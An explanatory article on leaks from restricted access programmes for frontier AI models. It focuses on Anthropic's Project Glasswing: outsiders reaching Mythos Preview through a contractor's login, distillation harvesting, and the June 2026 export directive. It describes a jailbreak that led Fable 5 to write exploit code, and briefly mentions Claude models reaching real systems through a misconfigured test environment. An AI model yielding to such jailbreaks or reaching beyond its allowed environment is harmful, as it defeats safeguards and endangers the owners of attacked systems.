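# Leaks from Restricted Access Programmes for Frontier AI Models

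## Restricted access programmes and the ways they leak

In a restricted access programme, the developer of an AI model lets only chosen organisations or people use it. Developers do this mainly with frontier models, the most capable of their time, when they think a model is too risky or too little tested to sell to everyone. The largest well-documented programme is Project Glasswing, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It gave the makers of widely used software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits security flaws far better than its predecessors. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations without naming them.

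A programme of this kind leaks when access to the model, the model itself or confidential information reaches someone the programme did not admit.

### Between internal use and general release

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes a scale of model release that runs from fully closed models, through staged release and access over a network, to models whose files anyone may download. A restricted programme sits near the closed end because the only outsiders who can use the model are those the developer picks.

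Most restricted access programmes use hosted access, in which the model stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers, and partners (the organisations admitted to the programme) send it requests and receive answers. Glasswing partners reach Mythos Preview through Anthropic's own service or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The alternative is to give partners the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer.

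A developer can offer one underlying model at two points on the scale. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and offered Mythos 5, built on the same model, to its restricted users. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explained that Fable 5 diverts some risky questions about hacking and biology to an older model.

Anthropic said it restricted access under Glasswing to give defenders a head start, and there is now some evidence that they got one. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 firms that had Mythos Preview with Chinese technology firms that Anthropic's ownership rules shut out. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch.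 The comparison is rough because Chinese firms publish flaws under different rules, and a published fix protects only customers who install it. Anthropic did not expect the lead to last. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many rivals would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

Developers also restrict access so that outside evaluators can test a model before the public gets it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, sorts evaluators' access into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Roughly, a black-box tester only sends prompts and reads answers, a white-box tester can inspect the weights, and a grey-box tester gets something in between. Greater access helps testers find more but also increases how much they could leak.

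Some restricted programmes are ordinary commercial trials. A developer that starts with a few customers can watch for uses it did not foresee and change its safeguards before a wider launch. Glasswing is partly such a trial. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage, after which partners pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they send to the model and $125 per million it produces. Government involvement is a more recent reason to restrict access. In June 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the Trump administration had approved, as reported in The Journal's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

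### Five things that can escape

| What escapes | Who can let it out | What the developer can do afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| News that the model exists | Staff of the developer or a partner; anyone who finds a badly secured file | Nothing |
| The ability to use the model | Anyone with a working login or key | Cancel the login |
| The weights | People who run the computers that store them; a partner only if it holds a copy | Nothing about copies already made |
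| The model's abilities | Anyone who can collect its answers in bulk | Block the collecting, but not recall the answers |
| What partners learn with it | Partners' staff, outside firms that check findings, maintainers who receive them | Hurry the fix |

News of Mythos got out before the programme began. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that *Fortune* was the first to reveal the model's existence, after a security lapse exposed details of it in a publicly accessible database. Nobody can withdraw a published story, but the harm is usually modest. It shows rivals what is possible and alerts thieves that there is something worth stealing.

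A leaked login is more serious but much easier to deal with, because every request goes through computers that the developer or its cloud provider controls. Cancelling a stolen login is a smaller version of what Anthropic did in June 2026, when it cut off access to two models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that the US government issued a directive against the new models three days after Fable 5's launch. Anthropic responded by revoking access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that the company announced on 30 June that the government had lifted its controls and that customers would get the models back.

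The developer has to know about the login before it can cancel it. A group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day of its announcement and, by Quiroz-Gutierrez's account, still had access about two weeks later. Cancelling a login also doesn't take back anything intruders have already obtained from the model, such as a working attack program.

A developer cannot cancel access to weights that someone has copied. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it published that model's weights, which people download more than 3 million times a month.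 According to Toh and Jain, the host of a model can monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and shut the model down. The developer loses all of these controls over each downloaded copy. Whoever holds a copy can also remove the safety training, as researchers did with Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

Both papers are about weights that a developer published on purpose. Stolen weights may spread more slowly, because a thief may keep them private and needs expensive hardware to run a frontier model. But the developer has no more control over a stolen copy than over a published one.

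The main argument for hosted access is that partners who never hold the weights cannot leak them, so admitting another hundred adds almost nobody to the group who could. The cloud companies are a partial exception because they also serve the model to others. If every partner were given the weights, any of them could cause a permanent leak.

Hosting protects a model's abilities less than it protects its weights, because distillation can copy some of those abilities without the weights. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. The copier sends many questions to the stronger model, saves the replies, and trains a weaker model on them. Developers also use distillation legitimately to make cheaper versions of their own models. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with nothing from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but its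 text answers. The small model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 24% to 65%. It gained less than two points on three tests outside mathematics, which suggests that a copier can get a skill without getting the whole model.

Anthropic's own research, reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), found that distilled models can gain dangerous abilities in hacking or biology even when the harvested answers contain little about either, and that they do not inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in raising the alarm, but the volume of harvesting is hard to dismiss. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed 16 million exchanges to three Chinese laboratories, which had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges over three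 months to operators affiliated with Alibaba alone.

All of these campaigns targeted models on general sale. Anthropic had seen none against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, probably because thousands of fake customers cannot hide among a few hundred real ones. A copier can still target their public sibling, Fable. The Chinese company Zhipu tried to extract Fable's hacking abilities, found its defences too hard and turned to an older model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* mentions White House claims that another Chinese company, Moonshot, did distil Fable.

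The other route is to buy the answers. Uren describes a grey market whose middlemen resell Claude to users in China at 70% to 90% below the official price and sell logs of those users' exchanges to model makers. A partner's stored transcripts of Mythos would be just as useful to a copier, who would never have to access Anthropic's systems. Developers can slow harvesting. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reported early evidence from Anthropic that new safeguards had cut the amount harvested by 90% to 99%, but no safeguard can protect answers that someone has already saved.

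Partners' findings can leak even if nobody misuses the model. Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about a month, and Mosk notes that most were still undisclosed at that point. Attackers could use unfixed flaws to break in, and the people who could leak them include many who have never used Mythos, such as a volunteer maintainer who receives a report about their own code. The developer cannot take back leaked details, but a fix makes them much less useful to attackers, at least against everyone who installs it. The developer and its partners can therefore limit the harm by getting flaws fixed before attackers learn of them. For some unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details, which lets it prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

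### Authorised spread

A restricted model also reaches more people when the developer or a government gives them access. This authorised spread is not a leak, so counts of leaks have to exclude it.

Access to Mythos widened quickly. Anthropic started with about 50 organisations and added about 150 in June 2026. In August it opened Mythos 5's security abilities to more defenders through security companies' products, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Independent researchers were outside the programme in April, but by October those with a paid account and a passport could apply for a Mythos model and expect a decision in two days, under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

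*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) makes a good argument for spreading access this way. It argues that limiting access to a small group means few defenders benefit, and which ones do depends on one company's private choices. It favours monitored access for many verified defenders. OpenAI's programme of that type reached thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

A leak becomes less valuable as more people get authorised access to a model. In April, a stolen Mythos login gave its holder access that almost nobody outside the programme had, but by October the same login only let the thief avoid an identity check and some safeguards. Wider authorised access also increases the number of people through whom the next, more capable model could leak.

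### The people behind one partner

Announcements give the number of partner organisations, not the number of people with logins. Some of these organisations are enormous, but each counts as one partner. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had joined Glasswing.

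Under the October rules of the Cyber Verification Program, a single approval can cover many employees. An administrator can add colleagues without a new application. The lowest of the three tiers has no default limit on their number, while the two higher tiers allow up to 75 and 25 people, all from the team named in the application.

If a company relies on contractors for testing, the testing firm is supposed to apply for access itself. But some contractors only sort through the results. Anthropic wrote that Glasswing's members were working with third parties to triage the model's findings, and these third parties learn about the flaws even if they have no access to the model.

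A partner may also serve other companies. A security firm can use Claude on a client's behalf if Anthropic approves that service separately, but the client may receive only the finished work and may not prompt the model. Approval does not carry over from one of a company's accounts to another. Anthropic also bars any firm with a Chinese majority owner, wherever it operates, so ownership can exclude a partner's affiliates (its parent, subsidiaries and sister companies). An engineer who lends a login to a colleague at a barred subsidiary has caused a leak, even if both believe they work for the same company.

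Glasswing's members now move to the highest tier, which allows 25 people per organisation, so 200 organisations could have up to 5,000 approved users. The early programme may have allowed more users per organisation. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the first 40 or so companies, which would mean an average of at least 50 at each. Lindner was guessing from experience, without Anthropic's records, but his estimate is of the same order of magnitude as the 5,000 users possible under the current limit.

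Neither figure includes the developer's own suppliers. Outside companies test and evaluate models for Anthropic on computer systems set up for that work, which it calls vendor environments. These companies' staff are not on any list of partners. Outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview with a login belonging to an employee of one of these contractors (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

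## Outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor, April 2026

The outsiders who used the contractor's login were a handful of people from a private online forum. They had reportedly used Mythos Preview regularly since its launch on 7 April, two weeks before Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported their access on 21 April. Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

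The news agency AFP counted this as Anthropic's third internal security problem in a month, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial*. The other two were presumably accidents in March, when the company exposed its own confidential material.

### Two accidental disclosures in March

Mythos became known through a leak after Anthropic left nearly 3,000 files in an unsecured data store that anyone could search. Alexandre Pauwels, a cybersecurity researcher working for *Fortune*, found them. MediaPost reported that they included images, research papers and draft blog posts, one of which described a new model. Anthropic blamed human error in setting up its content-management system and described the files as early drafts. A spokesperson then acknowledged the model and its name, Claude Mythos.

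Anthropic made another mistake on 31 March, when a software update exposed about 500,000 lines of source code, in some 2,000 files, from Claude Code, its programming agent. The company asked websites to take the copies down, but CPO Magazine's *Taking Stock of the Anthropic Source Code Leak* described the code as spreading widely anyway. Anthropic attributed the leak to "human error, not a security breach", in a statement quoted by The Information's *Anthropic’s Mythos Is a Security Powerhouse. It’s Also a Budget Buster*, and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data. The code passes a user's files and instructions to Claude and carries out its answers. It does not contain the model's weights, so nobody could run Claude with it.

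Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks* (2026) reported on 2 April, before Glasswing began, that Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, had written to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Gottheimer warned that the United States would lose a military advantage if anyone replicated Claude, and he worried that attackers would use the upcoming Mythos model. He also asked why Anthropic had rolled back some of its internal safety protocols.

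Neither accident let anyone use Mythos, and the method the outsiders reportedly used in April did not depend on either. People who hunt for unreleased models may have learned from the March files that a new one existed, but they would have learned it anyway from Anthropic's announcement on 7 April.

### How the group reportedly got in

The group used a private channel on Discord, a chat service, to collect information about unreleased AI models. The contractor's employee whose login they used was a member of the group, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

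The group had a login but still had to find Mythos, so it guessed the model's location from what it knew about the locations of earlier models. It used information from a breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that hackers had taken data from Mercor, some of it about Anthropic's past practices. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* described the Mercor information as publicly available, so the group probably did not have to break into anything to get it.

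The group tried several strategies to gain access, Euronews (2026) reported, and IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) mentioned internet search tools that security researchers commonly use. Jeff Brown, an expert adviser to IANS, a security research firm, called the breach "almost disappointing in its ordinariness". The group did not have to trick the model or break any encryption.

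The group had to guess where Mythos was, which suggests that Anthropic had not assigned the contractor's employee to test it, since Anthropic would presumably have told an assigned tester the location. The employee probably had permission to use other models, and the vendor environment accepted the same login for Mythos. If so, the system authenticated the user (checked who it was) without properly authorising the request (checking whether this user was allowed to use this model). Anthropic has not confirmed any of this. The employee may instead have had permission, and the other members may have had to find the model themselves because they were working outside the employee's usual tools.

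On either explanation, hiding the model's location gave little protection. Mercor was apparently not the company whose employee supplied the login, although Jungco noted in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* that it was unclear which vendor was involved. If they were different companies, the breach at Mercor made the other company's login more useful. Anthropic could have supervised that other company well and still not known that the Mercor breach had made Anthropic's naming habits public.

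Accounts of the method vary a little. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* attributed the access mainly to the guess and said only that the contractor's employee appeared to have helped. Tom's Hardware wrote that the employee opened the model to colleagues, which would make this a leak inside one company. Bloomberg, whose reporting the others summarised, described the users as members of an online forum, and its version is safer to follow.

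### What rests on the group's word

Many outlets covered the access, but most retold Bloomberg's story and so provide little independent confirmation. Bloomberg relied on documentation and on one person, who asked for anonymity for fear of reprisal. Euronews described a Bloomberg source as an employee of an Anthropic contractor, a description that also fits the group member who supplied the login. If they are the same person, much of what the public knows comes from someone with a strong reason to make the episode sound harmless.

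| Claim | What supports it |
| --- | --- |
| Outsiders could use Mythos Preview | Screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg |
| They got in on 7 April | The group's account |
| They used a contractor employee's login | Bloomberg's source; Anthropic's mention of a vendor environment is consistent with it |
| They built simple websites and avoided cyberattacks | The group's account |
| They could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | The group's account |
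| The activity stayed inside the vendor environment | Anthropic's early statements |

The claim that the group had access is the best supported, because a live demonstration is hard to fake. Anthropic's first statement did not confirm the access and referred to "a report claiming" it was unauthorised. The demonstration shows that the group could use the model on the day reporters watched, but not when its access began or what it did with the model at other times.

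Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* attributed the 7 April date to the group, and the claim about other unreleased models to one of its members. Both claims make the group look more skilful, so some caution is warranted. Tim Mackey, who works on software supply-chain risk at the security company Black Duck, compared Anthropic's publicity for Mythos to a challenge in a hacking contest where merely claiming to have got in counts as a success. Anyone seeking that kind of credit would be tempted to say they got in on the first day.

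The group said it was motivated by curiosity and used the model for "building simple websites". SiliconANGLE reported that the group avoided offensive tasks so that Anthropic would not detect it. Both explanations may be true. Fear of detection is weak protection, because a criminal who needed only one working attack might not mind losing access the next day.

### What the outsiders gained

The group used a restricted model for at least two weeks, if the date it gave is right. There are no reports that it obtained the weights or saw the software flaws Glasswing partners were finding, and Particle.news described the vendor environment as separate from the systems that serve paying customers. A handful of people building websites would also have collected far too few answers to copy much of the model by distillation.

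On the day of Bloomberg's story and the day after, when its investigation had barely begun, Anthropic said it had no evidence that its own systems were affected or that the activity had gone beyond the vendor environment. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* qualified this finding with the words "so far". The National CIO Review's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Slip Into Anthropic’s Mythos AI System* added that Anthropic had not confirmed how widely or for how long the group used the model, or whether the group found any software flaws while using it.

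The group could have done much more damage than it reportedly did, and would not have needed much expertise. The Next Web described an Anthropic test in which engineers without formal security training asked Mythos to look for serious flaws overnight. By morning they had complete, working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in).

Tech Brew pointed out that if one Discord group had found a way in, others might have too. This is a reasonable worry, since the method was simple and some of the necessary information was already public, but there is no public evidence that anyone else used it.

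The episode also somewhat damaged Anthropic's credibility while it was suing the US Department of Defense, which had blacklisted it as a supply-chain risk. The Next Web noted that Anthropic was arguing in part that it applied rigorous controls to its most capable models. The day before Bloomberg's report, President Trump had said that a deal between Anthropic and the Pentagon was possible. A Discord group had access to Mythos, but Axios revealed on the day of Bloomberg's report that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect critical American infrastructure, did not.

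### Whether the partner programme failed

Some commentators blamed the restricted release. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio Technologies, told SiliconANGLE that the "controlled release" had failed at its weakest link, before the model's capabilities were an issue. Quiroz-Gutierrez quoted David Lindner's argument that a leak was bound to happen because so many people at partner companies had access.

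The reported route does not fit Lindner's argument. The login came from one of Anthropic's development contractors, and no report has linked it to a Glasswing partner. AFP also reported, in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026), that the access occurred in a vendor environment. Anthropic would have used outside vendors even if it had admitted no partners, and the same employee could have lent the same login if Glasswing had included 10 organisations instead of about 50.

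If the claim about other unreleased models is true, it also suggests that the weakness lay in how Anthropic gave its contractors access to models in general, because admitting partners to Mythos could not have exposed those other models.

Glasswing may still have contributed to the breach. If the group did get in on 7 April, the announcement probably prompted the attempt, or at least the group learned from it that the model was in use and what it was called. A developer that tests a model quietly with its contractors gives outsiders less reason to go looking for it. Mackey's comparison with a hacking contest also applies, because announcing that a model is too dangerous for the public makes it a more attractive target. Every developer that runs a restricted programme openly has this problem.

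The Next Web called the episode a vendor security failure as much as a failure of model governance. That seems right, as long as "vendor" does not shift responsibility away from Anthropic, which decides which outside firms test its models and which models they can reach. The company also knew that insiders can be a weak point. In its October 2026 IPO filing, it warned that people with access to its systems could be a threat and that outsiders might pressure employees into sharing sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

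The case is evidence that a model can reach outsiders within hours of a restricted programme's launch, even if every partner keeps its promises. It does not suggest that a Glasswing partner leaked. A developer that responded by cutting its list of partners would be addressing the wrong problem, because better controls on contractors would have done more to prevent the access.

### What Anthropic has not explained

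Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. It has not said publicly how long the access lasted, how many people used it, which vendor was involved or who first noticed.

By the group's account, it had access for at least two weeks, from 7 to 21 April. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote on 23 April that the group still had access, but cited Bloomberg, so this may describe the situation two days earlier. Anthropic presumably cut off access soon after it learned which environment was involved, but no public statement gives the date.

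Jake Williams, another of IANS's experts, concluded that Anthropic was not detecting the intruders. This is a fairly good inference. The group could still demonstrate the model to reporters after two weeks of regular use, and Anthropic said it was investigating a report but did not mention any alert from its own monitoring. Somebody using a contractor's login to build test websites would also look much like a contractor doing ordinary work. But companies that spot an intruder sometimes watch for a while before they act, and they do not always tell the press what they already knew.

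Williams went further and argued that the failure to detect the access made Anthropic's warnings about Mythos less believable. In Williams's view, a company that really thought the model so dangerous would have watched it more closely, so Anthropic was holding back general release mainly because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. That does not follow, because a company can believe that its model is dangerous and still supervise a contractor's system badly. Anthropic's accidents in March suggest that it could be careless with things it wanted to keep secret. A shortage of computing capacity may also have been a reason, but the Discord group's access is not evidence for it.

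Anthropic has given a fuller public account of later incidents. In July 2026 it reported that Claude models had got into real computer systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration in a third-party evaluation environment let them reach the internet. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes the company had made since then and plans for an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The April case also involved an outside company, but in that case people gained unauthorised access to a model. Without a comparable public account of it, other developers that rely on contractors cannot learn which control failed.

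## Project Glasswing grows from 50 to 200 organisations, and SK Telecom is removed

Six weeks after the Discord group's access to Mythos Preview became public, Anthropic roughly quadrupled the number of organisations in Project Glasswing. Anthropic had authorised all of the new access, but the US government objected to one of the new partners, the South Korean mobile carrier SK Telecom. Ten days after the expansion, the government barred all foreign nationals from accessing Anthropic's two newest models.

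### Counting the partners

Some accounts give Glasswing about 40 partners in April and others about 50, because the lower figure excludes the partners Anthropic named at launch. The launch list had 12 names, including Anthropic's own, and adding the other 11 gives a little over 50, which matches the "approximately 50 partners" in Anthropic's progress report of 22 May.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It wanted more members from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and it estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect over 100 million people. Anthropic did not name the new members, but SC Media's *Anthropic grants Mythos access to 150 more organizations, plans wider release* cited a Financial Times report that they included the software company Okta, Samsung and the New York Stock Exchange. Analytics Insight's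 *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* also listed SK Telecom and the chipmaker SK Hynix. The countries listed in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* were all on good terms with the United States, and included Australia, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea.

Some of these members could not use the model for months. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reportedly joined in June, while Anthropic and the EU were still arguing over the type and scope of its access. It began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The figure of 200 is therefore best read as the number of organisations Anthropic had agreed to admit.

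*The Washington Post* reported, citing two anonymous White House officials, that Anthropic had submitted 111 organisations for government approval and then added about 50 more without promptly telling officials. The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban* summarised that story. SBS Star's *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* added that the administration had approved the 111, that Anthropic did not identify the others for several days, and that officials then began to consider export controls.

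These figures fit Anthropic's if the June group consisted of the 111 and the extra 50. That would be 161 newcomers, close to the announced 150, and about 210 organisations including the original partners. Axios reported "more than 200" at the time. The extra 50 could instead have been the original partners from April, but then the total would be only about 160, and officials would have had little reason to be surprised. Anthropic said in its announcement that the expansion followed weeks of close work with the government, which is compatible with the officials' account if the government had seen most but not all of the names.

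| Figure | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| 12 | Launch participants named in April, including Anthropic |
| Over 40 | Other organisations admitted in April, not named |
| About 50 | All outside partners before June |
| 111 | Organisations on the list Anthropic reportedly sent to the White House |
| About 50 more | Organisations reportedly given access without prompt notice to the White House |
| About 150 | Organisations added on 2 June, by Anthropic's count |
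| About 200 | All partners after 2 June |
| Over 100 | US organisations the government approved for Mythos 5 on 26 June |

### SK Telecom loses its access

SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier, invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023. Shortly after the June expansion, the White House asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access to Mythos because of alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied immediately, according to anonymous sources in WIRED's *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy*. Anthropic declined to comment.

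SK Telecom told a Korean newspaper that it had no ties to China and that the anonymous claims lacked "verified facts". The *Post* had not named the company, so South Korea's two other big carriers issued denials too. One of them, LG Uplus, uses equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, but said it had never applied for Mythos.

SK Telecom's own business in China is tiny. In 2024 it earned about $1.9 million there, mostly from investments, and employed seven people. It used to be much more involved. In 2004 it set up a joint venture, UNISK, with the state-owned carrier China Unicom, and in 2006 it bought $1 billion of bonds that became a stake of about 6.6% in China Unicom's Hong Kong-listed unit. It sold that stake in 2009 but still lists an investment in UNISK worth roughly $17 million, so "no ties" is a slight exaggeration. These ties would hardly have alarmed anyone if China Unicom were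 an ordinary company, but the first Trump administration restricted American investment in it in 2021, and in April 2026 the US communications regulator proposed barring American carriers from connecting their networks to it.

SK Telecom also belongs to SK Group, a conglomerate whose other companies have extensive interests in China, including semiconductors and energy. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* attributed the security concern to the group rather than to the carrier's own operations. That is plausible, but no official has explained the objection on the record.

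None of these reports alleges that SK Telecom misused Mythos or passed anything to China. Anthropic withdrew access it had authorised, so the case should not count as a leak. The two companies also maintained their relationship afterwards. On 17 June Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and signed an agreement with South Korea's science ministry that named SK Telecom among its local partners.

### Vetting a company and vetting its group

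A developer vetting a company can check who will use the model, how well the company protects its logins, and where it does business. SK Telecom could have passed all of these checks. Vetting its owners and affiliates means checking whether someone outside the approved team could gain access to the model or the findings.

A parent company can usually choose its subsidiary's managers and ask to see its security reports. Sister companies may share computer systems or security staff, so an engineer at one of them might read about a flaw without logging in to Mythos. An affiliate with factories in China depends on the Chinese authorities for permits, so the authorities have a way to put pressure on it. The approved company can be exposed to all of this even if it is honest.

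Anthropic's rule against firms with a Chinese majority owner would not have excluded SK Telecom, because SK Group is Korean. The White House seems to have used a broader test that covered the group's business in China. Applied strictly, that test would exclude a large part of Glasswing. Apple, a launch partner, manufactures and sells on a huge scale in China. SK Hynix, also part of SK Group, got access in the same expansion as SK Telecom. Semiconductors are among the group's main interests in China, yet none of the reports on the dispute mention a request to remove SK Hynix.

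Officials may have had a more specific worry about a phone company with an old connection to China Unicom, or they may have applied their test unevenly; the public evidence does not show which. Either way, a developer cannot predict the result of an unwritten test. Anthropic later required all users in the higher tiers to come from a named team. This helps keep logins away from sister companies, but does much less to stop findings from reaching them through shared staff and reports.

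### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, it received an export control directive covering both models. It had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive came in a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of the models, according to Axios' *Scoop*.

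The order did not apply to American users, but they lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality. Glasswing had vetted organisations, but an approved American bank or software company may employ thousands of non-citizens.

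The immediate trigger was a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards) found by researchers at Amazon, which is a Glasswing launch partner, a cloud host for Claude and Anthropic's largest investor. The researchers asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, also wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June. Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

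Fable 5 shares hacking abilities with Mythos 5, and only safeguards keep the public from using them. A jailbreak that worked on all kinds of hacking requests would have had roughly the same effect as leaking the restricted programme's partner logins to everyone.

Amazon's jailbreak was much narrower than that. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic wanted its product back, but outside experts broadly agreed with its assessment. About 100 security professionals, including Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, signed a letter urging the government to lift the controls. They wrote that models of this class were "quite good" at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good".

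The two sides disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the concern.

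SK Telecom's role is also unclear. A person close to the administration told WIRED that the carrier's access and Amazon's finding together convinced the White House that it could not trust Anthropic to safeguard its best models. A person close to Anthropic said the company saw them as separate issues, and noted that the government's letter mentioned neither the carrier nor China. But such a letter doesn't have to list every reason behind it. Officials who spoke to the *Post* said the administration had been considering export controls for several weeks, which would mean it started before Fable 5 was out. This supports the view that the partner list mattered. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* advised some caution about the *Post*'s story, since its sources were anonymous and the paper belongs to Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman.

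### Who kept access, and who got it back

The directive named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but not the older Mythos Preview, so some early partners kept using the Preview. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) cites Bloomberg's reporting and names two of them, the industrial security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco. ENISA was left without access. The result was odd if the aim was to contain dangerous hacking abilities, because the order took a heavily safeguarded model away from the public while the model that had caused the alarm in April stayed in use.

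On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to some "trusted partners", in a letter seen by Reuters (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reported that more than 100 companies and institutions regained or received access, and an anonymous source said that many were Fortune 500 companies. They may not be the 111 on the earlier list, because the June approval covered only American organisations and nobody has said that the lists were the same.

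The government lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers) that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick confirmed the decision and said the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to make sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests.

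Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but foreign Glasswing partners had to wait for Mythos 5. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the US government about their access, and ENISA waited until September. The US government still had influence over who could join, even after lifting its formal controls.

### The suspicion of Chinese access

During the dispute, the news site Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the US government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak Amazon found. If true, this would be far more serious than anything SK Telecom was accused of. But Semafor could not say how the government came to suspect this or what evidence it had. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in its conversations with the company, and that Anthropic prohibits the use of its products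 within China.

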